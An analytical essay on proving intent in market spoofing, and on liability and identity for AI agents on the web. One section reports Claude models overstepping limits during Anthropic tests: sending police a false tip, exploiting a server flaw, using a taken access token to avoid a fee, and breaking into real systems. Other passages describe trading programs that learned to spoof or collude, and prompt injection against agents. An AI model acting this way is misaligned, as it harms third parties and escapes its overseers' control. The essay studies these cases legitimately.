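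Yet her bid affects other traders' programs exactly as Coscia's did, and she placed it largely for the same reason. If spoofing is wrong because it misleads other people about demand, it is odd that her willingness to buy excuses her. The best defence of the distinction is that she isn't entirely misleading them, because anyone who reads her bid as an offer to buy 500 contracts at $99 is right and can sell to her at that price.

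A jury would still have to believe her. Partial fills would help show that she is willing to buy, because a willing buyer has no reason to withdraw her bid when someone sells her the first 20 contracts. But her bid starts behind 75 others. If it hardly ever trades, there will be few partial fills to examine, and a spoofer in the same position can claim to be willing to buy with little risk of having to do so.

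### The case against Logista

*CFTC v. Logista Advisors LLC*, a civil case in the federal district court in Chicago (docket number 1:23-cv-07485), involved orders of this kind. The CFTC accused the firm's owner and head trader, Andrew Serotta, of spoofing crude oil and natural gas futures between January and April 2020.

According to the complaint, Serotta would place an order for at least 200 contracts, trade smaller orders on the opposite side, and cancel the large order within three minutes. He could leave it open that long with little risk of it being filled because other orders were ahead of it. In one example, his order to sell 301 contracts was 50th in the queue at the second-best price.

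The CFTC counted 371 spoof orders and relied heavily on fill rates:

| Serotta's orders, January to April 2020 | Share of contracts filled |
|---|---|
| Alleged spoof orders | 1.42% |
| Smaller orders on the opposite side | 64.92% |
| His other orders for 200 contracts or more | 29.62% |

The last row, which compares Serotta with himself, is less damaging than it looks because some of the difference comes from how the CFTC identified the spoof orders. It looked for a pattern that included cancellation, so a large order that quickly filled in full would generally have ended up in the last row. The spoof orders were therefore bound to have a low fill rate whatever Serotta intended. The Coscia figure of 0.5% doesn't have this problem because it covered all his large orders on ICE.

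Serotta's trading over sixteen minutes on 19 February 2020 is harder to explain innocently. He placed fourteen orders for 301 contracts each, mostly alternating between buying and selling, and none of them traded. Meanwhile, he traded 2,874 contracts through smaller orders on the opposite sides. He ended with almost the same position he started with and about $26,000 in profit.

In September 2025 Logista and Serotta asked the judge to decide the case in their favour without a trial. Their central argument, according to Bott's *Energy Trader Tries To Sink CFTC Spoofing Case* (2025), was that the CFTC had no evidence that Serotta intended to cancel the orders when he placed them. A&O Shearman's *CFTC Agrees To Dismiss With Prejudice Spoofing Action Against Energy Trading Firm* (2025) adds that the defendants said the documents in the case didn't support the CFTC's theory, which relied mainly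 on an economist who had never traded commodity futures. They also argued that the orders were normal for fast-moving energy markets and indistinguishable from similar traders' orders and from orders the CFTC hadn't called spoofs.

On 15 December 2025 the two sides agreed to dismiss the case with prejudice, so the CFTC can't bring the same claims again. Each side paid its own costs. The case ended before any court had decided whether Serotta was spoofing, so Logista Advisors overstated the result when it called it a "full and definitive vindication". FX News Group's *CFTC agrees to drop lawsuit against Logista Advisors* quotes the judge commending both sides for their "settlement efforts". The agreement also doesn't establish that the defendants' arguments persuaded the CFTC. Cornerstone Research, a consultancy that worked for the defence, itself describes the outcome as an outlier among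 recent spoofing cases in *CFTC Drops Lawsuit in Spoofing Case*.

More than five years after the trades, no court had decided what Serotta intended, even though every order was on record and there was no doubt about who had placed them.

### Private notes, patterns and settlements

Investigators are in a much stronger position when a trader has written down his plans. In June 2026 Mingran Wang, the founder of an investment firm, pleaded guilty to securities fraud over a scheme involving more than 3,000 instances of spoofing in thinly traded shares of foreign companies. Sullivan & Cromwell, the law firm that defended Coscia at his trial, describes notes that investigators allegedly found on Wang's computer. One included the words "most important thing is to hide". Others included advice to randomise the pattern of trades and the idea of claiming never to have heard of spoofing.

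Wang allegedly placed the bait orders through one brokerage and his real orders through another, often in an account in his wife's name. Neither brokerage would have seen both halves of the scheme in its own records. Methods like these weaken statistical evidence, but hiding a pattern also gives investigators a reason to think the trader knew what it would reveal.

Without such notes, regulators usually infer intent from the trading itself. Patomak's *Spoofing Enforcement Cases and Steps to Protect Your Firm* describes a CFTC case from September 2025 in which a trader had filled about 88% of his genuine orders but only 2% of the contracts in his spoof orders. It also reports that in July 2025 the UK's Upper Tribunal upheld fines and bans for three traders in Italian government bond futures and called their strategy dishonest. The traders had often placed their large orders at the best price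 in the market, where a fill is most likely, but this evidently didn't prove that they wanted to trade.

Many cases end without a court testing the evidence. Orrick's *CFTC fines trader $200K for alleged ‘spoofing’ in Treasury futures market* (2026) reports a May 2026 settlement over about 50 alleged instances of spoofing in 2019. The trader paid $200,000 and accepted a one-month trading ban without admitting or denying anything. An innocent trader might also prefer those terms to years in court, so the settlement is weak evidence that the CFTC could have proved its case.

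### Fischel and Ross's objection

In 1991 the legal scholars Daniel Fischel and David Ross argued in the *Harvard Law Review* that the law should abandon the concept of manipulation. They wrote long before the spoofing ban, and mainly about people who try to move a price by actually buying and selling. Fischel later testified as a defence expert in the Oystacher case. The judge refused the CFTC's request to bar Oystacher from certain markets, but she did impose some restrictions on him.

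They start from the fact that a manipulator's trades are real. He pays for what he buys and delivers what he sells. As *Is Stock Manipulation Bad?* summarises the point, even if he has a fraudulent intent, prosecutors can't identify any bad conduct to go with it. A manipulative trade can therefore be defined only by the trader's purpose. Since an honest trade can look the same, a ban will deter some honest traders.

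They also thought the ban was unnecessary because manipulation is unprofitable. Suppose a manipulator buys shares and pushes the price from $10 to $11, paying $10.50 on average. When he sells, he pushes the price back to $10 and receives $10.50 on average. He also loses a little on every trade because he buys at the offer price and sells at the lower bid price.

*Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation* (Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg, 2018) gives the most thorough reply, which is that buying and selling don't always move the price equally. For example, if a manipulator buys heavily just before a company announces its earnings, other traders may suspect that the buyer has inside information and raise their prices sharply. After the announcement they have less reason to worry, so the manipulator can sell without pushing the price down as far.

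Spoofing is an even clearer exception. Coscia's large orders moved the price without being filled, so he had nothing to sell back afterwards and, with luck, the orders cost him nothing.

The fact that the orders were real doesn't settle the matter either. Anyone quick enough could have traded against Coscia's bids, but the bids gave a false impression of how much copper he wanted. Three precious-metals traders made a related argument in the Seventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Gregg Smith, Michael Nowak, and Christopher Jordan* (2025). According to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), they said spoofing wasn't fraud because it misrepresents supply and demand, not the asset itself, so the people they traded with got exactly what they had paid for. The judges rejected this argument and upheld their convictions.

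Fox and colleagues concede that proving purpose is the critical problem and that honest trades can look the same as manipulative ones. They propose inferring purpose by elimination. People trade because they have information, want to invest, need cash, or make a business of standing ready to buy and sell. If none of these reasons explains a trade that the trader expected to profit from, the trader must have meant to profit by moving the price.

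This works well against Coscia, because none of those reasons explains a large order that cancels automatically as soon as someone begins to fill it. But it works less well against Serotta, because a court has to know what ordinary energy traders do before it can rule out an ordinary reason. The complaint about an economist who had never traded commodity futures therefore challenged an important part of the CFTC's case.

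Fox and colleagues also want the required proof to depend on the kind of trade. If an executive's bonus depends on the share price at noon on Friday and she buys heavily at 11:55, there are few innocent explanations for the timing. But someone who buys shares and later sells them at a profit may have noticed that the company was undervalued. Traders who do this make prices more accurate, so before punishing someone for buying and reselling, Fox and colleagues would require proof that she had good reason to expect her purchases to move the price more than her sales would.

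A different response is to rely less on intent. In *Legitimate Yet Manipulative* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019), Gina-Gail Fletcher argues that a theory based on intent doesn't explain how an apparently legitimate trade harms the market, and that this was a key reason the CFTC lost a case against the trading firm DRW. For spoofing, at least, the harm is fairly clear. Market makers who keep losing money to false signals protect themselves by bidding lower and asking more, which makes trading more expensive for everyone.

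But harm doesn't distinguish the two kinds of cancelled bid either. When an honest trader withdraws a bid for 500 contracts because a related price has dropped, programs that bought because of the bid lose money just as they would if a spoofer had withdrawn it. European law forbids some misleading orders without requiring proof of intent, but it makes an exception for traders with legitimate reasons, so someone still has to decide what the trader's reasons were.

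## Intent when software makes the decisions

Prosecutors could convict Coscia because he had described his scheme to a programmer before the programs traded, so the software did what he intended. An AI agent can do something that nobody intended. Suppose a trader tells an agent to sell ten futures contracts for the best price it can get before the market closes. The agent offers ten at $101, bids for 500 at $99, waits for other programs to react, sells the ten and cancels the bid. The trader never thought about a second order, and the developer, who built a general-purpose assistant, never thought about futures.

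The US ban on spoofing covers someone who bids "with the intent to cancel the bid". Suppose a trader's software agent places a bid that has no use in its plan except to be cancelled. The trader is answerable for the bid because it came from her account, but she didn't intend to cancel it. The agent planned the cancellation, but it isn't a person (the Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's assistant a tool). Neither fits the whole definition, although the exchange's log looks the same as if the trader had done it all herself.

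There may be better evidence of purpose when an agent makes the decisions than in most human cases, because many agents write out their reasoning before each step and the developer may keep it. A line about placing a large bid to suggest demand would be strong evidence against a trader who wrote it in a notebook, but in an agent's log it incriminates nobody unless the trader or the developer read it and let the agent carry on. The log also isn't fully reliable, because a model's written reasoning sometimes leaves out what determined its output.

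### Whose intent, and what would show it

If someone had the software written to do something forbidden, courts can rely on that person's intent, as they did with Coscia. The natural evidence is the design documents, the code and the programmer's testimony. The programmer's own intent is harder to establish. Jitesh Thakkar's company built a trading program for Navinder Sarao, who later pleaded guilty to spoofing with it. At Thakkar's trial in 2019, the judge acquitted him of conspiracy, the jury couldn't agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped them.

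A user may set a goal and tell the agent to reach it by any means. Her prompt shows that she didn't care about the method, but not that she intended a particular crime. American courts treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it. That could cover a trader who switched off her agent's activity log after a colleague warned her about its bids, but not one who had never wondered how the agent worked. Even proof that a trader knew what her agent was doing might not be enough, because the spoofing ban requires intent.

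If software learned the conduct in training, its developer may have had no guilty intent at the start, but the developer's position changes once it finds out. If a test shows that a trading program cancels its large bids whenever its small offer sells, a firm that still puts the program on the exchange has more or less chosen that behaviour. The test results and the messages about whether to release the program would show what the firm knew.

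Investigators can also test software by running it again, which they can't do with a human defendant. They could run a copy of the program in a simulated market thousands of times, with and without a small order to sell. If the large bids disappear when there is nothing to sell, the program probably placed them to help the sale. This works only if the firm kept the version that traded and the simulated traders react roughly as real ones do.

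Finally, a third party may mislead the agent. A web page can contain hidden text that an agent mistakes for instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. If such a page tells a customer's agent to order 400 consoles instead of one, the guilty intent belongs to whoever planted the text. US federal law treats a person who wilfully causes someone else to commit a criminal act as having committed it himself, although a court may still have to decide who "someone else" is when an agent carries out the act. The shop sees only that the customer's account ordered 400 consoles. The agent's record of the page it received could clear the customer, though a dishonest customer might plant the text on his own page and send his agent there.

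### Programs that learned to manipulate or collude

Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train programs that learned to manipulate simulated markets. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours the actions that earn more. The developer chooses the reward, and the program works out how to earn it. Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard modelled spoofers this way in *Learning Unfair Trading* (2015) to work out what encourages them.

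In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2023) put a hand-written spoofing program into a simulated stock market and trained a recogniser to identify its sequences of orders. Byrd then replaced the spoofer with a program whose only goal was profit. The new program learned to spoof on its own, as the most profitable strategy available. This isn't very surprising, since nothing in the reward discouraged spoofing.

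In the last experiment, Byrd used the recogniser to adjust the program's reward. Suppose, for illustration, that honest trading earns 100 and spoofing earns 130. If the program loses 50 whenever the recogniser detects spoofing, spoofing earns only 80 and the program learns to trade honestly. Byrd's program stayed profitable but earned less than it could have by spoofing. A developer who knows of this method and uses nothing like it looks careless. But the method also rewards a program for finding manipulation that the recogniser misses.

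The best-known numbers come from work on prices rather than trading. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello simulated two competing firms whose programs set prices over and over again. Each program chose among 15 prices, remembered only the previous round and learned from its own profits. The programs couldn't communicate. The researchers measured how far profits had risen above the competitive level:

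profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A firm that would earn $20 under competition and $30 under full collusion has a profit gain of 80% if it earns $28. The programs typically reached between 70% and 90%. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other did the same, and over the next few rounds both returned to the high price. Cartels punish members who cheat in the same way. US antitrust law generally forbids price-fixing only if the firms agreed to it, and here there was no agreement.

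Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji brought the question to financial markets in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). Their simulated traders had private information about an asset and learned by trial and error how heavily to trade on it. They learned to hold back, which kept their joint profits above the competitive level. In some markets the threat of punishment kept them from trading more heavily, as it had kept the pricing programs in line. In markets with more random trading, the cause was a shared flaw in how they learned. A program that traded heavily and lost money through bad luck tended to stop trading heavily for good. If every program has that flaw, they all profit because the others hold back too, and an investigator looking for anything resembling an agreement would find nothing.

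These results show that a reward for profit can be enough to produce conduct that would be illegal if people planned it, but not that this has happened on a real exchange. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on stable strategies, in a market where nothing else changed.

### Claude and the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes actions the company's Claude models took on real websites during tests and internal work. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had "minimal real-world impact".

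In July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's submission, which included the words "I recall seeing someone matching the description", although the page contained no description. The model left the name and contact fields blank.

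Pennsylvania makes it an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime when you know you have none. A person who typed the tip that the model sent would fit this definition closely. But nothing suggests that anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip at the time. The company had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't ruled out submitting forms.

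Anthropic says Claude seems to have been "producing example content for the task" and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. That may well be true, but the police could not have learned it from the tip, which reads the same whether it came from a prankster or a test. The explanation also comes from the company that would bear the blame. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, which studies AI oversight, welcomed the disclosure in a statement quoted by Bot Mutiny but said it underlined the need for independent verification.

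According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police found the tip in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, more than two months after the model sent it, and told the police in early October.

Other cases look more like a person bending rules to finish a job. Anthropic calls this "persistence" and says it accounts for most of the behaviour it found. Claude Mythos Preview needed a university's online tool for a scientific analysis but couldn't reach it, so it exploited a flaw in a script to run commands on the university's server. During a researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token (a string of characters that works like a password) from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. The researcher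 evidently wanted the statistics, but that doesn't show the researcher wanted them without paying.

When software repeats an action, the people running it may have had more reason to know about it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's tests filed 20 visa applications on a US government website, one in May and 19 in August. If someone at Anthropic had noticed the first and left the test unchanged, the other 19 would be much harder to excuse, but the dates alone don't establish that anyone noticed.

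An earlier set of incidents resembles the case of the misled agent, except that the models were misled by a mistake rather than an attacker. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four tests in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left them online.

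A person who honestly believed a break-in was an exercise would lack the usual criminal intent. But Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. It also found "recklessness", meaning a willingness to do harm in narrow pursuit of a task.

### Carelessness and liability for someone else

In law, recklessness usually means knowing about a serious and unjustified risk and taking it anyway. Proving it requires showing what somebody knew, but not that they wanted the result. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's rules, for instance, forbid entering orders with intent to disrupt orderly trading or with reckless disregard for their effect on it. A firm that ignored repeated warnings about its program could break that rule without wanting to mislead anyone.

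A firm is negligent if it takes less care than a reasonable firm would, whatever anyone there was thinking. The Philadelphia tip fits negligence better than it fits a crime that requires knowledge. Anthropic sent a model to perform tasks on random live web pages, and its list of forbidden actions did not mention forms, which many web pages contain.

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on negligence law, argues that developers shouldn't be excused because the exact chain of events that led to a harm was new or obscure, though it expects them to make that argument. The article's position seems right, since Anthropic didn't have to foresee a false murder tip to foresee that the model might send a stranger something false.

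Another approach is to hold the principal, the person or firm an agent acts for, liable for what the agent does. Employers are already liable for many wrongs that employees commit at work, even if the employer was careful. But the employee must normally have committed a wrong. If the wrong requires a state of mind and the software has none, there is no wrong for the principal to be liable for. Extending employers' liability to AI agents therefore doesn't solve the problem of intent unless the law also changes what counts as a wrong.

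*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes addressing the problem at the design stage, by building agents that obey the law themselves. Such an agent would refuse to place a bid that it planned to cancel, and wouldn't need to prove its purpose to anyone. That would prevent many violations, but courts would still need a rule for cases where the design failed.

### Europe's ban on misleading signals

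A legislature can also define the offence by its effect. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), does this for financial markets. Under Article 12, manipulation includes placing an order that "gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price. The trader's intent isn't part of that definition.

A trader has a defence if she "establishes" that the order was placed "for legitimate reasons" and conforms with "an accepted market practice". She must prove both. An accepted practice is one that a national regulator has formally approved under the next article, and regulators have approved very few. A market maker who cancels a bid because a related price has dropped therefore can't rely on good reasons alone. Her better argument is that the bid was never misleading, because she was willing to trade when she placed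 it.

That argument makes purpose relevant again, because whether a bid for 500 contracts gives a false signal of demand depends partly on whether anyone wanted 500 contracts. The annex to *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* addresses this with a list of warning signs, such as orders that change the best available price and are withdrawn before anyone trades on them. But it adds that these signs don't "necessarily" amount to manipulation "in themselves", so a regulator still has to look at the rest of the trading.

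Even so, the European rule works much better in the case of the trader whose agent bid for 500 contracts. A regulator can show that the bid misled others and served no purpose except to help the small sale, without having to find a person who planned it. Intent matters more for the penalty. A companion EU directive requires member states to make market manipulation a crime, at least when it is serious and intentional. It seems sensible to impose fines for misleading effects and reserve prison for people who mislead deliberately, particularly if the software chose the method.

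On the web, a test that judges actions by their effects would cover the false tip, which was likely to mislead the police whatever the model was doing. It would do little about resale, because a single purchase affects the shop the same way whoever makes it.

### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) think that AI programs, at least current ones, don't have intentions the way people do, so a law that depends on intention could give immunity to anyone who uses a program. Their general solution is for the law to treat AI programs in ways it already treats people and companies.

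Rules that depend on intent can be applied to software in two ways. One is to presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. The other is to hold the people behind the program to an objective standard. Those who design, maintain and deploy it would have to take reasonable care, even where a human doing the same thing would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly. If a human would face a stricter standard, such as a trustee's duty of the highest care, that standard would also apply to the program's work.

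Ayres and Balkin give a reason for treating software more strictly than people. The law often requires proof of a guilty mind because people who fear punishment may also give up innocent and valuable conduct. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), for example, the Supreme Court required proof that a man prosecuted for online threats had some awareness of how others would take his words. Ayres and Balkin argue that this concern doesn't apply to software, because a program has no liberty to protect and doesn't censor itself out of fear.

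A bill that Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner introduced in December 2023 took a similar approach. As Ayres and Balkin describe it, the bill would have removed the requirement of a guilty mind for securities violations involving AI, unless the person responsible "took reasonable steps" to prevent them. The bill expired when that Congress ended.

The presumption that people intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions works badly for spoofing. An honest market maker's program will foreseeably cancel nearly every order it places, as a spoofer's will, so a court would presume that both intended to cancel.

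The duty of reasonable care is more promising. A court could ask whether the firm tested its program for spoofing before using it, whether it tried a recogniser like Byrd's, and how it responded to any alarms. The firm would still need a definition of spoofing, but it can run its own program repeatedly, which makes the program's purpose easier to study than from an exchange's log.

A duty to test software properly would fall on the people who use it, and could deter some of them from using it. If a trader cancels orders by hand, the government has to prove what she intended. If she uses a program, she might have to show that she tested it properly, and a small firm might decide that the program isn't worth the risk. Ayres and Balkin reasonably argue that nobody should get a lower duty by replacing a person with software, but their proposal gives the trader a higher one. The best justification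 for this is scale, since a poorly tested program can repeat a mistake tens of thousands of times before anyone notices. That is a better argument for civil fines and compensation than for prison.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, dispute the starting point. They cite experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and formed their own strategies, and propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. According to the law firm Jones Walker, they would attribute that conduct to developers, users or others, without making the system a legal person. This suits spoofing better than presuming intent from foreseeable results, because a court could examine whether the bid served any purpose in the agent's plan other than to mislead.

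Both proposals need a human or a company that can be held responsible. Ayres and Balkin write that human beings are "always the real parties in interest". But Shruti Rajagopalan, in an abstract published in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), says that agents sometimes act with no identifiable human in a position of responsibility. If someone starts an agent anonymously on rented computers and walks away, a duty of reasonable care does little for the people the agent harms until somebody identifies that person.

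### Proving good faith in security research

The web has at least one explicit test of good purpose. Security researchers look for flaws in websites so that the owners can fix them, often using the same methods as thieves. In May 2022 the U.S. Department of Justice for the first time directed prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA (*Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*).

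The definition, which Legal News reproduces, has three requirements. The researcher must access the computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a flaw in good faith, must do so in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use what they learn primarily to make such systems or their users safer. The model that ran commands on the university's server would not meet the first requirement, because it ran them to finish an analysis and not to test the server.

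The policy is only guidance for prosecutors. Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022) says they "should decline prosecution", but Krebs on Security's *What Counts as “Good Faith Security Research?”* (2022) points out that a researcher can't use the policy as a defence in court and that the website's owner can still sue.

Two people might each change the account number in a shop's web address and see a stranger's order. One plans to warn the shop, and the other plans to sell the data. Their requests are identical, and the third part of the definition concerns what happens to the information later, so even a complete record of the visits couldn't show whether the policy protects either person.

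The researcher can create evidence of her intent by writing down a plan beforehand, using two accounts of her own so that no stranger's data appears, and reporting the flaw promptly. If the shop invites testing under published rules and she follows them, she has the owner's permission and doesn't need to rely on her motives.

Reporting a flaw is weaker evidence of good intent than it seems, because a thief who fears discovery can report one too. In 2016 two hackers took data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers and demanded money. Uber made the theft look like research by paying them $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which normally rewards researchers for reporting flaws, and having them sign non-disclosure agreements. A jury later convicted Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing an official investigation and concealing a crime.

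An AI agent could give an honest researcher somewhat better evidence of her intent. Her prompt might tell the agent to stop as soon as it has confirmed the flaw and to copy nothing, and the developer's copy of that prompt would have a date she couldn't change. A thief can type the same prompt, but he is less likely to let the agent stop after one record, because he would have to give up the data he came for.

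## Registration and proof of identity

A shop can't read the prompt a customer gave her agent, but it can ask who is behind the agent and turn away anyone who won't answer. Once it knows who is behind an agent, it can judge that visitor by past conduct and punish misbehavior.

Registration deters abuse more when the registered identity is worth more to its owner. Suppose a reseller gains $100 on each console and the shop eventually catches one purchase in twenty. His average loss per purchase is a twentieth of what he loses when caught, so resale becomes unprofitable only if being caught costs him more than $2,000. A free email account costs nothing to replace, and an internet domain costs perhaps $10 a year, but a trading firm that loses access to an exchange may lose its whole business.

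### Software, developer, user and authority

Suppose Ana tells Basket, a fictional shopping agent from the fictional company Basket Labs, to buy a coffee grinder for up to $60. The shop might want to know that the program is Basket, that Basket Labs supplies it, that it is acting for Ana, or that Ana authorised this purchase. Proving one of these doesn't prove the others. For example, Basket Labs can prove that it built the program without proving that Ana asked for anything.

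South treats authenticating the agent and authenticating the user as separate problems, and adds that a service must also record which permissions the user meant to delegate. The usual tool for this is the OAuth standard. Ana would log in at the shop herself and approve a list of permissions, and the shop would then give Basket a token that allows only those actions. The shop could cancel the token later without closing Ana's account.

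OAuth tokens help only if the shop has built an interface that accepts them. An agent that clicks through the ordinary pages in Ana's browser uses her login cookie, which lets the agent do anything she can do and doesn't identify Basket. South also warns that people who face thousands of permission requests will approve them by reflex. If they do, even a formal grant of authority is poor evidence of what they wanted.

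*Towards an Agent-First Web* proposes that each request declare the agent's identity, the human it represents and its intent. A reseller can declare a false intent, but if he says a console is for his own use and the shop later finds it advertised for sale, the shop can hold that false statement against him.

### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth is a draft standard for proving where an automated request comes from. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing it. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) is the group's draft of 1 September, which expires in March 2027 unless a newer version replaces it. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google.

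The method uses a pair of keys, which are long numbers that a program generates together. The private key produces a signature for a piece of text. Anyone with the public key can check the signature but can't produce one. The check fails if even one character of the text has changed. The process has five steps.

1. Basket Labs generates a key pair and keeps the private key secret.
2. It publishes the public key in a directory, a small file at a fixed location on its own domain.
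3. When Basket requests a page, it signs a short text. This must include the shop's domain or the page's full address, the location of the directory, the times at which the signature was created and expires, a code derived from the public key, and a tag that marks the signature as Web Bot Auth.
4. Basket sends the request with the signature, a list of the signed parts, and a header called Signature-Agent, which points to the directory.
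5. The shop fetches the directory, finds the key that matches the code, and checks the signature and the times. It can keep a copy of the directory for later visits.

Suppose Basket requests the grinder's page at ten o'clock and signs only what the draft requires.

| Part of the request | Value | Signed |
|---|---|---|
| Site | The shop's domain | Yes |
| Signature-Agent | Basket Labs' domain | Yes |
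| Created | 10:00 | Yes |
| Expires | 10:05 | Yes |
| Key code | The code for Basket's key | Yes |
| Page | Coffee grinder | No |
| Login cookie | Ana's | No |

The shop has never dealt with Basket, so it fetches the directory from Basket Labs' domain, finds the key and confirms the signature. If a stranger names Basket Labs in the header but signs with his own key, the check fails because the directory doesn't list that key. The shop can't reuse Basket's signature to pose as Basket at a rival's site, because the signed text includes the shop's domain.

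However, unless the agent also signs the page's address, which the draft allows but doesn't require, anyone who obtains a copy of the request before 10:05 can attach its signature to a request for any other page at the same shop. The signature also doesn't cover the contents of a form unless the agent adds a digest, a short code computed from those contents. Without a digest, the signature on an order for one grinder would also be valid for an order for 400. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours, which would still give a thief plenty of time to reuse one.

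A stolen private key is worse. Basket Labs can delete the matching public key from its directory, but shops may keep using their saved copies until they expire, which takes a day in the draft's example. The draft provides no faster way to revoke a key.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a key from Basket Labs' directory signed those parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show "whether the Agent is benign, or whether the request is authorized". It also doesn't identify Ana or show that she wanted a grinder. A reseller can buy a domain, publish a key and sign four hundred orders correctly, and if the shop blocks his domain, he can buy another. The draft isn't designed to prevent this, because it is for honest operators who want websites to recognise their agents.

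Proof of identity mainly lets the shop tell that today's Basket comes from the same source as yesterday's. The shop can then admit, slow down or block Basket without being fooled by imitators. This is useful because many requests labelled as ChatGPT or Perplexity come from somebody else.

A missing signature doesn't identify who sent a request, because ordinary browsers don't sign theirs. The sender may be a person, an honest agent whose developer hasn't adopted the standard, or someone trying to avoid identification. A shop that wants to block unsigned agents therefore still has to recognise them by their fingerprints.

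### Lists of verified bots

Somebody has to judge behaviour separately from identity, and Cloudflare does this for many websites. To become a Verified bot on its network, software must identify itself honestly, through Web Bot Auth or an older method such as a published list of IP addresses. It must also not be abusive, which includes obeying robots.txt and keeping to a reasonable request rate. Since 1 July 2026, agents that sign their requests have counted as Verified too. Cloudflare now labels each entry "Direct" or "Intermediary", depending on who can operate the software.

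The Decoder reports that Cloudflare used to let all verified bots through automatically, but that a bot's category will now determine its access. Cloudflare's *More visibility into bot traffic with BotBase and Attribution Business Insights* (2026) names categories such as Search, Agent, Training and Transact. The rule therefore takes some account of purpose again, but only the general purpose of a product, so Ana's agent and a reseller's can both belong under Transact.

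In October, Cloudflare acknowledged in *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) that identity alone doesn't guarantee responsible behaviour, and announced that it would keep checking bots after listing them. Rijo (2026) reports in *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules* that Cloudflare will move a listed bot to a lower trust band if it disobeys robots.txt or a server's request to slow down. Site owners will choose which bands to admit. Cloudflare gave no start date for the system.

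These checks cover behavior that Cloudflare can observe on its own network. They are a sensible addition to a signature, but neither would detect a reseller who obeys robots.txt and shops slowly.

### Agent registries and permission manifests

Cloudflare controls its own list, but *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a common format for lists that anyone could publish, even as a plain file on a public server. Each entry links to a key directory or to a "card" that describes an agent. The developer can use the card to give a contact address, the agent's purpose and its expected request rate, and to state whether it acts on users' requests or crawls by itself. The developer can also claim that the agent obeys robots.txt. If the card doesn't include this claim, websites should assume that the agent doesn't obey it.

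The latest version is dated 27 October 2026. The working group hasn't adopted it, most of its privacy section is still blank, and how a signed request should point to a card is undecided.

Everything on a card is the developer's own claim, and the draft forbids websites to treat it as verified behaviour. Websites can still catch some false declarations by comparing the card with the agent's traffic, as when an agent declares "search" but fills shopping baskets. An older version of Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy* treated a mismatch between declared purpose and traffic as grounds for removal. This comparison doesn't reveal an agent that declares "shopping" and buys for resale, because its traffic is consistent with its card.

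*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposed in January that websites publish a permission manifest, a file listing what agents may do. The manifest covers actions, whereas robots.txt covers which pages a program may fetch. A forum could let agents press "post" up to ten times an hour, require a human's approval before an agent follows a link, or put certain buttons off limits. The software that drives the agent's browser can check rules like these before each click. Other rules, such as a requirement to end any new username with "bot", are written in ordinary language and depend on the model to follow them.

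The manifest doesn't identify anyone, and by design nothing enforces it. Marro and colleagues want websites to check whether an agent follows the published rules instead of trying to judge whether it has malicious intent. This is an improvement for a rule about the number of posts, which the forum can count, but a rule against resale would be as hard to check in a manifest as in a contract.

So far the proposal comes with a program that helps agents read manifests and another that helps site owners write them. Its success depends on whether the makers of popular agent software build it in. They would need to be careful, because a hostile site could use the ordinary-language rules for prompt injection.

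### How far crawlers obey robots.txt

Website owners have relied on voluntary compliance with robots.txt since 1994, so there is some evidence on how well it works. Marro and colleagues observe that the big search engines have consistently obeyed the file and that scrapers often ignore it. They attribute the difference to incentives. A search engine and a website usually both benefit when people can find the site, whereas the people running scrapers just want as much data as possible.

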